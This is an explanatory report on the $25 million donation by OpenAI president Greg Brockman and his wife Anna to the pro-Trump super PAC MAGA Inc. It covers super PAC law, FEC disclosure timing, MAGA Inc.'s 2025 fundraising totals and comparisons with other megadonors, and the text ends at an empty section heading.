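# Greg Brockman's $25 million donation to the pro-Trump super PAC MAGA Inc.

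## The donors, the super PAC and the rules on political money

In September 2025 Greg Brockman, the president and a co-founder of the AI company OpenAI, and his wife Anna gave $12.5 million each to MAGA Inc., the main super PAC supporting President Donald Trump. A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, as long as it gives nothing to candidates and does not coordinate its spending with them. The $25 million gift became public in January 2026. It drew attention partly for its size and partly because the Brockmans had almost no history of political giving. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, also has a large stake in federal AI policy. The money was the Brockmans' own and not the company's, though people have argued ever since about how much that distinction matters.

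### Greg Brockman

Brockman grew up in North Dakota, on what he has called a hobby farm. He briefly attended Harvard and MIT, then dropped out in 2010 to become the fourth employee of the payments start-up Stripe, and later its first chief technology officer. In 2015 he started OpenAI with Sam Altman, Ilya Sutskever and others. Goldman (2025) writes in a Fortune profile, *Meet the power broker of the AI age*, that Brockman was in effect OpenAI's chief executive in its early years, until Altman took the title in 2019.

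OpenAI's board removed Brockman as a director in November 2023, when it fired Altman, but both men were back at work within days. In August 2024 Brockman began a sabbatical of about three months. Press reports at the time attributed it to the strain his demanding style put on colleagues, while an OpenAI spokesperson told Goldman that the break was Brockman's own decision. He returned that November to run a new group called Scaling, which secures and manages the computing power OpenAI uses to train and run its models.

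Brockman's job at OpenAI brought him close to the federal government. On the day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, OpenAI announced the Stargate Project at the White House, with Trump present. Stargate is a joint venture with Oracle and SoftBank to invest up to $500 billion over four years in American data centers and related infrastructure. Goldman reports that by November 2025, OpenAI had committed roughly $1.4 trillion to 30 gigawatts of computing capacity, with Brockman as the executive in charge. OpenAI's revenue was about $13 billion a year, according to the same report. Building on that scale requires land, electricity, permits and imported equipment, and government decisions affect all of them.

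Brockman also attended a White House dinner for technology executives in September 2025, the month of the gift, and praised Trump there for his "optimism" about AI. In October he went to a fundraising dinner for Trump's planned White House ballroom. An OpenAI spokesperson told Goldman that he had gone in a personal capacity and had not given to the ballroom. A Washington technology consultant, whom Goldman does not name, separated Brockman from the company less sharply, saying that he puts his money in places where Altman might not but "does not go sideways with Sam on company strategy". The consultant's impression came from friends who had worked at OpenAI and concerned business strategy, so it does not show whether anyone else at OpenAI was involved in the gift.

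Brockman has become much more powerful since then. In April 2026 Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business and ranked second to Altman, took medical leave. Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026) reported that Brockman would run the product organization while she was away. The arrangement became official in May. In July Simo stepped down permanently, and her duties went to Brockman, the chief financial officer Sarah Friar and the chief strategy officer Jason Kwon. CNBC's sources described Brockman as the "new second-in-command", according to PYMNTS's *Greg Brockman Takes Over OpenAI Product Business After Fidji Simo’s Departure* (2026).

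Brad Lightcap, a former chief operating officer, and Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer, also left in August. Dresser wrote on LinkedIn that leaving was her own decision, according to Axios' *OpenAI replaces revenue lead as Greg Brockman builds his presence* (2026). The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity* reports instead that Brockman called to tell her that her time at the company was ending. If that is right, he was by then removing senior executives himself. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* describes him as involved at every level of the company and quotes a person familiar with the changes who called him "a founder in founder mode."

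When Brockman and his wife gave the money, he was an OpenAI co-founder with a very large infrastructure job. He did not yet run the products, and he was not yet Altman's deputy in the way he is in late 2026. The situation people object to today, with OpenAI's second-in-command a leading Trump donor, took shape about ten months after the donation.

### Anna Brockman and the couple's wealth

Much less is publicly known about Anna Brockman. She and Greg married at OpenAI's offices in November 2019, with Sutskever officiating. She gave $12.5 million of the donation in her name, and the couple presented their turn to politics as a joint decision.

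According to a profile in The Information, the pair had avoided the limelight until they decided to become a presence in national politics. In November 2025 they attended a White House state dinner for the Saudi crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, and posted pictures of themselves with Elon Musk, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. They attended two other White House dinners that fall. They also went to the Kennedy Center Honors, an arts gala that Trump had revamped, and dined later that evening with one of the honorees, the actor Sylvester Stallone.

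Nothing in their earlier giving suggested a donation like this. Before September 2025, Greg Brockman's largest federal contribution was $2,700 to Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign in September 2016, according to *A New Generation of MAGA Megadonors Is Emerging*, an analysis of campaign finance records by the Washington news outlet NOTUS. The change surprised some people close to him. The Clinton contribution is weak evidence of his politics, though, because it was a single modest donation made nine years earlier, and $2,700 was the most the law then allowed one person to give a candidate for a single election.

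The couple could easily afford the later gift. In May 2026 Greg Brockman testified in court that his stake in OpenAI was worth nearly $30 billion and that he had put in no money of his own, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI president discloses his stake in the company is worth $30B* (2026). The stake makes him one of the company's largest individual shareholders, as Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) noted. He was testifying in a lawsuit that Musk, another OpenAI co-founder, had brought against the company, Altman and Brockman over OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit origins. The jury found for OpenAI later that month because Musk had sued too late.

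The $25 million gift is less than a tenth of one percent of the $30 billion OpenAI stake, equivalent to about $830 for a household worth $1 million. This comparison slightly overstates the couple's means, because the gift was in cash while the $30 billion is a valuation of shares in a company that was still private. The figure also dates from May 2026, when investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion, up from about $157 billion in the fall of 2024. The Brockmans wrote their checks between those dates, when the stake was very probably worth less than it is now. If it was worth a third of the later value, the gift was still only about a quarter of one percent of the stake.

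Brockman's stake in OpenAI also gave him a financial interest in federal AI policy, whether or not that interest prompted the gift. Almost all of his fortune depends on the company, so a federal decision that changed its value by one percent would have changed his wealth by about $300 million at the May 2026 price.

### How a super PAC differs from a campaign

Federal law caps what a person may give to a candidate. According to the website PolicyRisk, the cap for 2025 and 2026 is $3,500 per candidate per election. Primary and general elections count separately, so a donor can give one candidate $7,000 over a full cycle, and a married couple can give $14,000. PolicyRisk also lists a cap of $44,300 a year on gifts to a national party committee. An ordinary political action committee, or PAC, which may pass money on to candidates, can take up to $5,000 a year from one person.

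Super PACs have no such ceiling because of two court rulings from 2010. The Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections*, a briefing for members of Congress, traces their origin to *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission*, in which the Supreme Court allowed corporations and unions to spend without limit on elections. The Court reasoned that truly independent spending does not create corruption or the appearance of it, because the candidate has not arranged the spending and so has nothing to trade for it. Two months later, in *SpeechNow v. Federal Election Commission*, a federal appeals court reasoned that if independent spending cannot corrupt, neither can a donation to a group that only spends independently, so the government has no good ground for capping such donations.

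The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which collects and publishes campaign finance reports, then issued opinions that put the rulings into practice. Super PACs may accept unlimited sums from individuals, companies, unions and other committees, according to the FEC's *Contributions to Super PACs and Hybrid PACs*. They may not accept money from foreign nationals or federal contractors, according to Campaign Legal Center's *PACs, Super PACs and More*. The contractor ban applies to the business itself, so the executives and shareholders of a company with federal contracts, including its president, may still give their own money.

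A super PAC can raise unlimited money, provided it stays independent of candidates and parties. It cannot give them funds, but it can make independent expenditures, mostly advertising that openly calls for a candidate's election or defeat. An archived FEC page, *Super PACs and Other Independent Expenditure Filers*, states that nobody may make such expenditures in concert with a candidate, a campaign or a party, or "at the request or suggestion of" one.

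This test fits MAGA Inc. awkwardly because the judges in 2010 had in mind outsiders supporting a candidate on a ballot, whereas Trump holds office and is not running for anything. A ban that Congress passed in 2002 probably matters more in his case. It bars federal officeholders, and any organization they establish, finance, maintain or control, from raising or spending money on federal elections outside the ordinary caps. A super PAC can support a sitting president, and he can welcome its support, but he cannot lawfully run it, so any claim by Trump to control MAGA Inc.'s money is a legal matter as well as a political one.

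### Why a September gift surfaced in January

Super PACs must report the name, employer, occupation and ZIP code of anyone whose gifts to them total more than $200, and the FEC puts the reports online. The reports list the employer even if it had no part in the gift, which is one way a company's name becomes attached to an executive's private donation.

The law is less strict about how quickly donations must be disclosed. In a year without regular federal elections, such as 2025, a PAC may choose to report monthly or twice a year. If it reports monthly, it must disclose a September donation by October 20. If it reports twice a year, its January to June report is due on July 31 and its July to December report on the following January 31, so a donation from early September can legally go undisclosed for nearly five months. Super PACs must report some advertising spending within 24 or 48 hours,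 but that requirement doesn't cover donations they receive.

The first news reports of the Brockmans' gift came at the start of January. Bloomberg Government's *Schwarzman, OpenAI’s Brockman Boost $102 Million Trump War Chest* (2026) appeared on January 2, four weeks before the year-end filing deadline, and gave totals from the start of July. The date is not odd in itself, because committees may file early and must file extra reports around any special election they spend on.

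Because of the delay, Goldman's profile of Brockman, published on November 5, 2025, did not mention the gift to MAGA Inc., made about two months earlier. The profile covered his politics at some length, including the White House dinners, a trip to Tokyo where he appeared with Trump, the denial about the ballroom, and the millions he was putting into Leading the Future, a super PAC funded by AI investors and executives. The couple had announced that donation on X. For the rest of 2025, readers could learn about the donation Brockman had chosen to announce, but not the one to the president's own super PAC.

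The delay follows from a filing schedule open to any PAC, and the committee chooses the schedule, not the donor, so the delay is not evidence of concealment. Still, a donor who gave in September 2025 could expect some months of privacy. In an election year PACs report at least quarterly, so the same gift in September 2026 would have been public by mid-October.

### MAGA Inc.

Trump's allies first set up a super PAC under the MAGA Inc. name in September 2022, two months before he announced his third run for president. The committee that received the Brockmans' money files with the FEC under number C00892471. SFGATE's *OpenAI exec becomes top Trump donor with $25 million gift* (2026) describes the group as Trump's primary fundraising vehicle. News reports routinely call it "Trump's super PAC", which is accurate politically but not legally.

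MAGA Inc. kept raising money after Trump won in 2024, even though the Constitution bars him from a third term. It raised more than $289 million in 2025 and entered 2026 with over $304 million in cash on hand, according to NOTUS. The Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, calculated that 96% of what the group raised came in donations of $1 million or more.

The group said it would spend the money on the midterm elections of November 2026, which decided control of Congress. A president whose party loses the House or the Senate loses much of his power to pass laws and can expect investigations, so Trump had reason to want a large fund even with no campaign of his own. The fund can also have some influence before it is spent, because a member of Congress who is thinking of opposing the president has to consider how $300 million could be used against them in a primary.

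NOTUS suggests that the money could both help Republicans in the midterms and endear the donors to Trump. Caps on gifts to candidates and parties left few ways to pursue either goal on a large scale, and MAGA Inc. was the super PAC most closely tied to the president. But a donor could give the same amount out of admiration for Trump's policies, to help elect a Republican Congress, or in the hope of a favor. SFGATE read the Brockmans' gift as a sign of Greg Brockman's allegiances and also as an attempt by OpenAI to win over the administration. The claim about OpenAI needs evidence that the company was involved.

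## What the filings show about the gift

MAGA Inc. received the Brockmans' money on September 12, 2025. The committee made the gift public in a report it filed with the FEC on January 1, 2026, which is SFGATE's source for the September date.

Greg and Anna Brockman gave $12.5 million each, according to Particle.news' *Tech and AI Executives Lead 2025 Mega-Donations to MAGA Inc*, which summarizes an NBC News review of FEC records. Most news stories credited the whole $25 million to Greg. The Particle.news summary wrongly calls him OpenAI's chief executive, but Brennan Center's *Pro-Trump Super PAC Raises Record-Breaking $305 Million* (2026) also attributes the $25 million to both of them.

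The filing is strong evidence of the gift's size and date because MAGA Inc.'s treasurer has to certify each report as true, correct and complete to the best of his knowledge, and false statements carry legal penalties. According to NOTUS, Greg Brockman also acknowledged on X the day before the filing that he and his wife had started making political contributions.

The gift can be confusing to look up in the FEC's records because MAGA Inc. has two accounts. It is technically a hybrid PAC, as Campaign Legal Center's *Complaint* (2026) explains. One account takes capped donations and can give money to candidates. The other, the "non-contribution account", works as a super PAC and holds all of MAGA Inc.'s money.

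MAGA Inc.'s *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2025), which covers January to June, shows zero on the line for contributions from individuals. The committee reported all $176,908,595 that it took in under "other federal receipts", a line the FEC's form describes as being for dividends, interest and the like. It marked the donations there "non-contribution", which means that they went into the account without caps, not that donors lent the money or bought something with it. A gift of $12.5 million could lawfully go only into that account because it was far over the other account's cap.

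### Why the January report stops at December 22

The report that disclosed the gift covers July 1 to December 22, 2025. MAGA Inc. was filing twice a year at the time, so its next regular report would have run to December 31. The report probably ended earlier because of the December 2 special election for a U.S. House seat in Tennessee.

The Federal Election Commission's *Filing Dates for the Tennessee Special Election in the 7th Congressional District* (2025) sets the dates for the extra reports that PACs must file if they spend on the race and do not file monthly. For spending on the December vote, the post-election report had to cover activity through December 22 and reach the FEC by January 1. The period each report covers must begin the day after the previous report's period ended. MAGA Inc.'s previous report ran through June 30, so the extra one had to start on July 1.

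Michigan Public's *Democrats and Republicans are pouring money into a special election in Tennessee* (2025) reported that MAGA Inc. had spent more than $1.6 million on the race by election day. The Brennan Center later put the total at $1.7 million, spent in support of the Republican, Matt Van Epps, who won. MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that runs a news feed, says this spending is why the filing became public. MEXC is a weak source on election law, but the reporting period's start and end dates both match the FEC's rule exactly, and it's hard to think of another explanation that fits so well.

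The rule also explains why MAGA Inc. filed on January 1, a holiday. The report was due that day, and the FEC does not extend deadlines that fall on nonworking days, so the timing alone does not suggest an attempt to bury bad news.

The public could have learned of the gift on any of four dates, depending on when MAGA Inc. first spent money in Tennessee:

- If it had spent on the October 7 primary by September 17, it would have owed a report on September 25. The gift was five days old at that cut-off and would have been in it.
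- If it had first spent on the December election by November 12, the report would have been due on November 20.
- Because it first spent after November 12, the report was due on January 1.
- If it had stayed out of Tennessee, the gift would have appeared in the regular year-end report, due on January 31.

MAGA Inc. seems to have narrowly missed the November cut-off. NBC News Clone's *Trump super PAC jumps into deep-red Tennessee special election*, an adapted copy of an NBC News story, describes the committee's first spending on the race as a little over $15,000 for phone calls to voters. MAGA Inc. reported the calls on a Friday in the week that early voting began, probably November 14. The January report supports this timing because it covers the period from July 1. If the committee had filed a report in November, the January one would have started on November 13.

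The near miss seems more likely to reflect the ordinary practice of phoning voters when early voting starts than an attempt to keep large donors out of the news for another six weeks. A committee determined to delay disclosure as long as possible could have skipped a race in a district that Trump had carried by 22 points.

### The half-year and full-year totals

News stories in early 2026 often mixed two sets of MAGA Inc. figures. In its January 1 report, the committee disclosed about $102 million raised since July 1 and $294 million on hand on December 22. NOTUS reported $289 million raised and $304 million on hand, which are figures through the end of the year.

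CNN's coverage shows how the figures got mixed. Schouten (2026), in *Trump's super PAC builds a nearly $300 million cash stockpile*, took the figures $102 million and $294 million from the FEC filing. In an updated version, *Trump’s super PAC builds $300 million cash stockpile, fueling unrivaled fundraising pace*, she kept the $102 million but replaced the $294 million with $304 million, a figure the committee had released that Friday. Both numbers in the update are correct, but they have different end dates. The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman donates $25 million to Trump's MAGA Inc* wrongly gives $294 million as the year-end balance.

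The figures fit together once the year is divided at the two cut-off dates:

| Period in 2025 | Raised | On hand at the end |
|---|---|---|
| January 1 to June 30 | $176.9 million | $196.1 million |
| July 1 to December 22 | about $102 million | about $294 million |
| December 23 to 31 | about $10 million | $304.4 million |
| Whole year | about $289 million | $304.4 million |

Subtracting the two longer periods from the year's total leaves $10 million for late December. The committee's bank balances independently support this figure. MAGA Inc.'s *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) for January, filed in February 2026, lists an opening balance of $304,395,525.76, about $10 million more than the committee held on December 22. MAGA Inc.'s *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) of December 3 lists the same opening balance, so the committee had not revised the number in the meantime.

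Later data also support the annual total. *Who funds MAGA INC.?*, a page on the election-spending tracker PaidForPolitics, puts the committee's receipts from the start of 2025 to October 14, 2026 at $449.4 million. MAGA Inc. reported receiving about $160.4 million of that in 2026, which leaves about $289 million for 2025.

The $305 million in the title of the Brennan Center's analysis is the amount MAGA Inc. raised after the November 2024 election, not its year-end balance. The two figures are close because the committee had spent so little. Judging by the change in its balance, it spent only about $4 million between July 1 and December 22, so nearly all of the Brockmans' $25 million was probably still in the bank when 2026 began.

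### The gift as a share of the total

The $25 million was 24.5% of what MAGA Inc. raised between July 1 and December 22, and about 8.7% of what it raised in all of 2025. Stories that described the gift as nearly a quarter of the committee's fundraising were correct only for the July-to-December period.

The half-year percentage is high partly because other donors were giving less by then. Without the Brockmans, MAGA Inc. would have raised about $77 million from July to December, less than half of the $177 million it raised from January to June. The gift looks more important in one respect, because it offset part of this decline. But MAGA Inc. already had $196 million at the end of June and was spending very little of it, so it had no apparent need for the money in September.

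The gift's share of MAGA Inc.'s receipts has kept shrinking as other donors have given more. The committee raised another $170.3 million in 2026 up to November 23, according to its December filing. The Brockmans' September gift is about 5.4% of everything the committee has taken in since the start of 2025.

Three donors gave $56 million, or 55%, of the $102 million that MAGA Inc. raised in the half-year. The Brockmans gave $25 million. Foris Dax, which operates the cryptocurrency exchange Crypto.com, gave $20 million, and the private equity investor Konstantin Sokolov gave $11 million. Bloomberg Government correctly reported that the three provided more than half of the total. In the Reuters story *Trump-aligned MAGA Inc. super PAC enters 2026 with $300 million stockpile*, Singh (2026) wrote that they provided nearly half, which would be true only if the committee had raised more than $112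 million.

The remaining $46 million came mostly from other rich donors. Fox News counted 25 donations of at least $1 million in the half-year.

### Whether the Brockmans were the largest donors

SFGATE called Brockman a "top Trump donor" in a headline, and several outlets described the gift as the largest of the period. Whether it was the largest depends on the dates used and on whether Brockman and his wife count as one donor.

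As a couple, the Brockmans were the largest donors between July 1 and December 22, giving $5 million more than Foris Dax. Over the whole year they ranked second to Foris Dax, which gave $30 million in all, according to the Brennan Center. They tied with the pipeline company Energy Transfer and its chief executive, Kelcy Warren, who together also gave $25 million. The Brennan Center's count starts with the 2024 election, so it includes a few weeks of 2024, when MAGA Inc. had only just registered with the FEC. Foris Dax gave another $5 million in January 2026.

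Counted separately, Greg and Anna each gave $12.5 million in the half-year, less than Foris Dax and slightly more than Sokolov. Over the longer period, each also ranks behind the investor Jeff Yass, who gave $16 million. He gave $15 million of that in the first half of 2025, when it was the committee's largest donation, according to an earlier NOTUS article.

| Counted as | July 1 to December 22, 2025 | 2024 election to the end of 2025 |
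|---|---|---|
| A couple ($25 million) | Largest | Second, level with Energy Transfer and Warren |
| Either spouse alone ($12.5 million) | Behind Foris Dax | Behind at least Foris Dax and Yass |

Campaign finance law treats the Brockmans as two donors. For most questions about the gift, such as why they made it and whether it influenced anyone, it makes more sense to count them as one, because they gave equal amounts in the same month and presented the decision as joint. Anyone who combines their donations should also combine those of Energy Transfer and Warren, as the Brennan Center does.

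These rankings cover only the donors that MAGA Inc. had to name. In 2025 the committee also received more than $21 million from Securing American Greatness, a pro-Trump group that does not disclose its donors. Some of that group's donors may have given MAGA Inc. more than its public records show.

### What the FEC does not ask

A PAC has to identify the donor and enter the date and amount of each donation and the donor's running total for the year, but the form has no space for the donor's reason for giving. MAGA Inc.'s entries for the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, for example, show $500,000 on February 3, 2025, and $2.5 million on March 31, along with his firm, a16z, and his position there.

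A PAC must state the purpose of every payment it makes, so MAGA Inc.'s report for January 2026 lists $10,000 for "fundraising consulting" and $7,500 for "research consulting". The FEC does not require a stated purpose for the donations a PAC receives, even one of $12.5 million.

A PAC also doesn't have to report who asked for the money or what a donor discussed with the committee. The FEC requires campaigns, party committees and leadership PACs, which politicians use to support their allies, to disclose when registered lobbyists collect large sums for them, but its notice on the Tennessee election does not include super PACs in that requirement. By the middle of 2025, MAGA Inc. had held several dinners that cost at least $1 million a plate, with Trump present, according to NOTUS. On the form, a donation that paid for a seat at one of these dinners would look the same as one from someone who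 never met the president.

MAGA Inc. received the money on September 12, but the Brockmans may have decided on the gift or promised it weeks or months earlier. The filing alone therefore cannot establish whether the administration knew about the gift when it made a particular decision. If the government did something that helped OpenAI in August 2025, for instance, the administration might already have known that the money was coming.

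These filings would not reveal whether a donation was part of a quid pro quo, the exchange of money for an official act. The entry would be the same whether the donor had received a promise from the White House or simply admired the president, and MAGA Inc.'s treasurer could truthfully certify it in either case.

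## How the Brockmans compare with other large donors

The Brockmans' $25 million gift was large but not unusual by MAGA Inc.'s standards. The Brennan Center traced 96% of the committee's money to donors who gave at least $1 million, and 62%, or about $189 million, to donors who gave at least $5 million. The Brockmans supplied roughly an eighth of that $189 million.

The gift would have been a much larger share of the money raised by most other political groups. Groups supporting Joe Biden raised $57 million in the year after his election, according to the Brennan Center. The Congressional Leadership Fund, the main super PAC for House Republicans, raised about $71.3 million in 2025, according to NOTUS. MAGA Inc., by contrast, had more than 70 donors of at least $1 million in the first half of 2025, according to a press release by the advocacy group Public Citizen in Insider NJ's *Trump's MAGA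 Inc. SuperPAC Donor List* (2025).

### How reporters identified new donors

Two news organizations searched FEC records for large MAGA Inc. donors who had given little before. In January 2026, NBC News looked up the earlier federal gifts of donors who had given MAGA Inc. at least $1 million since the 2024 election. More than a dozen had never before given anyone close to 10% as much. NBC News Clone's *New megadonors with major business before the government back Trump's super PAC* reproduces the analysis.

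This test is based on a donor's largest earlier gift rather than their lifetime total, so someone who had written many smaller checks could still count as new. Alex Karp, the chief executive of the software company Palantir, is a borderline case. He had written many five-figure checks to politicians, mostly Republicans. The largest, $90,000 in 2023 to a fundraising committee affiliated with Senator John Cornyn, was 9% of the $1 million he later gave MAGA Inc.

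NBC News also seems to have applied its cut-off loosely. Its article discusses Elizabeth Fago, a Florida donor who gave MAGA Inc. $1 million, as a new megadonor, although she had given the Republican National Committee exactly 10% of that amount, $100,000, in 2002. Jerry Jones, the owner of the Dallas Cowboys, gave $1 million and had made a six-figure donation in 2016. Greg Brockman meets the cut-off much more easily than any of them, because his largest earlier gift was about 0.02% of the $12.5 million he gave in his own name.

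NOTUS used full-year data for 2025 and looked for donors with "little or no history" of federal giving, without setting a numerical cut-off. It named five: the Brockmans, Crypto.com, Konstantin Sokolov, the venture capitalist Asha Jadeja and the nursing-home operator Ben Landa, who gave $5 million in August. Together they gave about $76 million, or 26% of what MAGA Inc. raised that year. Most of the other people NBC News named gave between $1 million and $2.5 million each, so adding them would raise the share by only a few percentage points. The newcomers identified in the two reviews were an important source of money, but most of the committee's money came from other donors.

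Trump had attracted new megadonors before. Talking Points Memo's *Trump Spawned a New Group of Mega-Donors* carries a ProPublica analysis of 29 people and couples who had increased their political giving at least tenfold since 2015. Each had given less than $1 million in total before giving at least $1 million to Trump and the Republican Party. ProPublica's count covers several years and many committees, while NBC News looked at one super PAC over about a year. The two counts aren't directly comparable, so it is hard to say whether 2025 brought an unusual number of new donors.

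### The main donors of 2025

In the table below, a first-time megadonor is one who had not given $1 million to any political committee before the November 2024 election. The dates and amounts for January to June come from MAGA Inc.'s mid-year report. The figure for Stephen Schwarzman, chief executive of the investment firm Blackstone, comes from a CNN story carried by the California television station KEYT. The comparison includes Karp, who gave a few weeks before 2025 began, because NBC News counted him.

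| Donor | Given to MAGA Inc. | Date | Industry | Earlier federal giving | First-time megadonor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foris Dax (Crypto.com) | $30 million | $10 million on February 14, $20 million after July 1 | Cryptocurrency | None | Yes |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | $25 million | September 12 | AI | Greg: gifts of $2,700 in 2016 and 2018 | Yes |
| Jeff Yass | $16 million | $1 million on January 17, $15 million on March 6 | Trading; TikTok investor | Longtime Republican megadonor | No |
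| Konstantin Sokolov | $11 million | November | Private equity | A few four-figure gifts | Yes |
| Asha Jadeja | $5.1 million | $100,000 on January 15, $5 million in the fall | Venture capital | $33,400 to a Clinton committee in 2016 | Yes |
| Tools for Humanity | $5 million | January 14 | Digital identity and cryptocurrency | None reported | Probably |
| Elon Musk | $5 million | June 27 | Rockets, cars and AI | Largest donor of the 2024 election | No |
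| Stephen Schwarzman | $5 million | December | Private equity | Longtime Republican megadonor | No |
| Marc Andreessen | $3 million | $500,000 on February 3, $2.5 million on March 31 | Venture capital | $77 million with Horowitz for the 2024 elections | No |
| Ben Horowitz | $3 million | $500,000 on February 4, $2.5 million on March 31 | Venture capital | $77 million with Andreessen for the 2024 elections | No |
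| Alex Karp | $1 million | December 2024 | Data software; government contractor | Five-figure gifts, up to $90,000 | Yes |

Among individuals new to giving on this scale, the Brockmans gave the most, more than twice as much as Sokolov, the next largest. The only new donor that gave more was Crypto.com's operator. Its lack of earlier donations means less than an individual's would, because federal law bars companies from giving to candidates or party committees. But the company could have given to a super PAC in earlier elections and did not.

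Established donors also spread their money more widely. Musk gave more than $65 million to federal candidates and committees in 2025, according to NOTUS, and only about 8% of it went to MAGA Inc. Yass gave nearly $54.5 million, about 29% of it to MAGA Inc. He gave $10 million each to the anti-tax Club for Growth PAC, a school-choice PAC and a PAC backing the Republican politician Vivek Ramaswamy, according to Truthdig's *Who's the Biggest Money Behind the Throne?*.

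The Brockmans split their $50 million equally between MAGA Inc. and Leading the Future. A Brennan Center article from October 2025 put their commitment to Leading the Future at $50 million, but Brockman later told OpenAI staff that he had no plans to give the remaining $25 million (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). Donors of this size don't usually write just two very large checks. The pattern suggests narrow interests, though a couple new to politics might have known of fewer groups to give to.

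The Brockmans fell in the national rankings as the midterms approached because other donors gave much more. Truthdig ranked Greg third among midterm donors early on. In November 2026 the couple were among the country's 16 largest donors of the election cycle, according to a Vanity Fair profile summarized in InternetUA's *Дружина співзасновника OpenAI стала одним із найбільших спонсорів Республіканської партії* (2026).

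### Brockman's giving before 2025

News reports differ on the size of Brockman's largest earlier donation. NOTUS and NBC News both found a figure of $2,700 in FEC records, but Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI cofounder backs Trump with millions, arguing AI is bigger than politics*, which draws on a WIRED story, lists it as $5,400 to Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign.

The legal limits at the time probably explain the difference. Donors could give a campaign up to $2,700 for the primary and another $2,700 for the general election, and campaigns reported the two amounts separately. A donor who gave Clinton the maximum for both would have given $5,400 in total, but no single entry in the FEC's records would exceed $2,700. This fits NBC News's description of "a handful of $2,700 contributions" by Brockman. His largest single contribution was therefore $2,700, and $5,400 was most likely his total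 for Clinton's campaign.

The 2025 gift was just as unusual whichever of the two figures one uses, because $12.5 million is thousands of times larger than either. The FEC data also include a less noticed gift of $2,700 that Brockman made in 2018 to Patrick McHenry, then a Republican congressman from North Carolina. The Revolving Door Project, a group that tracks corporate influence on government, notes that McHenry has since taken advisory roles at financial technology companies, including Brockman's former employer, Stripe. Because Brockman made maximum-size gifts to a Democrat and a Republican two years apart, he looks more like someone who had barely taken part in politics before 2025 than a committed Democrat who changed sides that year.

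Brockman's wealth is also recent. When he gave to Clinton, OpenAI was a nonprofit research lab less than a year old, and he could hardly have given anyone $25 million. New billionaires haven't had the money to be megadonors before, and because AI is a young industry, this probably explains part of what the NBC News and NOTUS reviews found. His recent wealth doesn't explain why he chose MAGA Inc.

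### Gifts by other AI leaders

Several other people and companies in the AI industry gave to Trump's committees. Andreessen and Horowitz, whose firm has invested in many AI start-ups, each gave MAGA Inc. $3 million. The chip maker Advanced Micro Devices gave $1 million on January 14, 2025, six days before Trump's inauguration. Karp gave $1 million to the inaugural committee around the time of his gift to MAGA Inc.

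The Brennan Center lists Sam Altman among the AI figures who gave millions to the super PAC and the inaugural fund. MAGA Inc.'s mid-year report has no entry under Altman's own name, but it shows $5 million from Tools for Humanity, an identity-verification and cryptocurrency company that he co-founded and chairs. MAGA Inc. received that money eight months before Brockman gave. Tools for Humanity is separate from OpenAI, so its donation, like the Brockmans', did not come from OpenAI.

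Including Musk's $5 million, these AI-linked gifts to MAGA Inc. total $18 million, less than the Brockmans' $25 million.

The Brockmans were even further from the norm at OpenAI. According to a tracker run by the newsletter Citation Needed, the company's other executives made the sort of donations that lobbyists and senior managers often make. In March 2025, for example, the strategy chief Jason Kwon gave $3,300 to the campaign of Mark Warner, a Democratic senator, and Chris Lehane, who runs global affairs, gave $1,400. The AI news outlet Transformer, which follows donations to a smaller set of AI-related campaigns, lists $12.6 million from OpenAI employees, of which $12.5 million is Greg Brockman's gift to Leading the Future. The other leading OpenAI donors on its list each gave $7,000 to Scott Wiener or Alex Bores, two Democratic state legislators who had sponsored AI safety laws and were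 running for Congress.

These records don't suggest that OpenAI's executives were giving to MAGA Inc. as a group. That is some evidence that the gift was the Brockmans' own, though not strong evidence, because a company that wanted good relations with both parties could be content for one executive to support Trump while others gave to Democrats.

The closest parallel to Brockman may be Tom Brown, a co-founder of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, although his gifts were far smaller. *Anthropic’s Billionaire Co-Founder Completes Conservative Rebrand* (Shultz, 2026) reports three earlier federal donations, found in FEC records and confirmed as Brown's by matching addresses: $35 to Bernie Sanders in 2016, $250 to a Democratic congressional candidate in 2021 and $2,900 to another in 2022. In 2026 Brown gave $250,000 to the Senate Leadership Fund, a Republican super PAC, and $5,300 to Marsha Blackburn's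 campaign for governor of Tennessee, according to *Anthropic Co-Founder Tom Brown Made More Donations to Conservative Causes* (Shultz, 2026).

Brown's wife, Michelle Valentine, began giving to Republicans in April 2026, after the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February and the company sued in March. Shultz sees the couple's donations as a conveniently timed change of image. The Wall Street Journal reported that the couple had privately called themselves allies of the Republican Party, a claim that could be both sincere and convenient. Brown's super PAC gift was one hundredth the size of the Brockmans' and went to a committee for Senate Republicans rather than to MAGA Inc. It shows that an AI founder could approach the party in power without writing a very large check.

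Musk, who also runs an AI company, later gave far more than the Brockmans. He had put at least $90 million into the midterms by the end of June 2026, according to Fortune (2026), after saying in 2025 that he would cut back on political giving. Shultz cites at least $276 million more since July, much of it for a super PAC supporting Ken Paxton, the Republican Senate candidate in Texas. The total, about $366 million, is more than seven times what the Brockmans gave to MAGA Inc. and Leading the Future combined.

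Andreessen, Horowitz and their firm had given $115.3 million by late August, which put them first in a New York Times ranking that RecentlyHeard reposted as *Meet The Megadonors Who Have Poured $1.2 Billion Into The Midterms* (2026). Fortune reported in June 2026 that Larry Ellison quietly gave $45 million to a pro-Trump group before his company Oracle, OpenAI's partner in Stargate, took on a leading role in the project.

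The Brockmans are no longer the only donors to have given MAGA Inc. $25 million. The casino heiress Miriam Adelson gave that much in May 2026, and the building-supplies billionaire Diane Hendricks gave the same amount. The Badger Project's *Hendricks gave $25M to MAGA Inc., her largest recorded political donation ever* (2026) calls these the largest individual donations to the committee, which is true only if Greg and Anna Brockman count as separate donors.

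### What the new donors had in common

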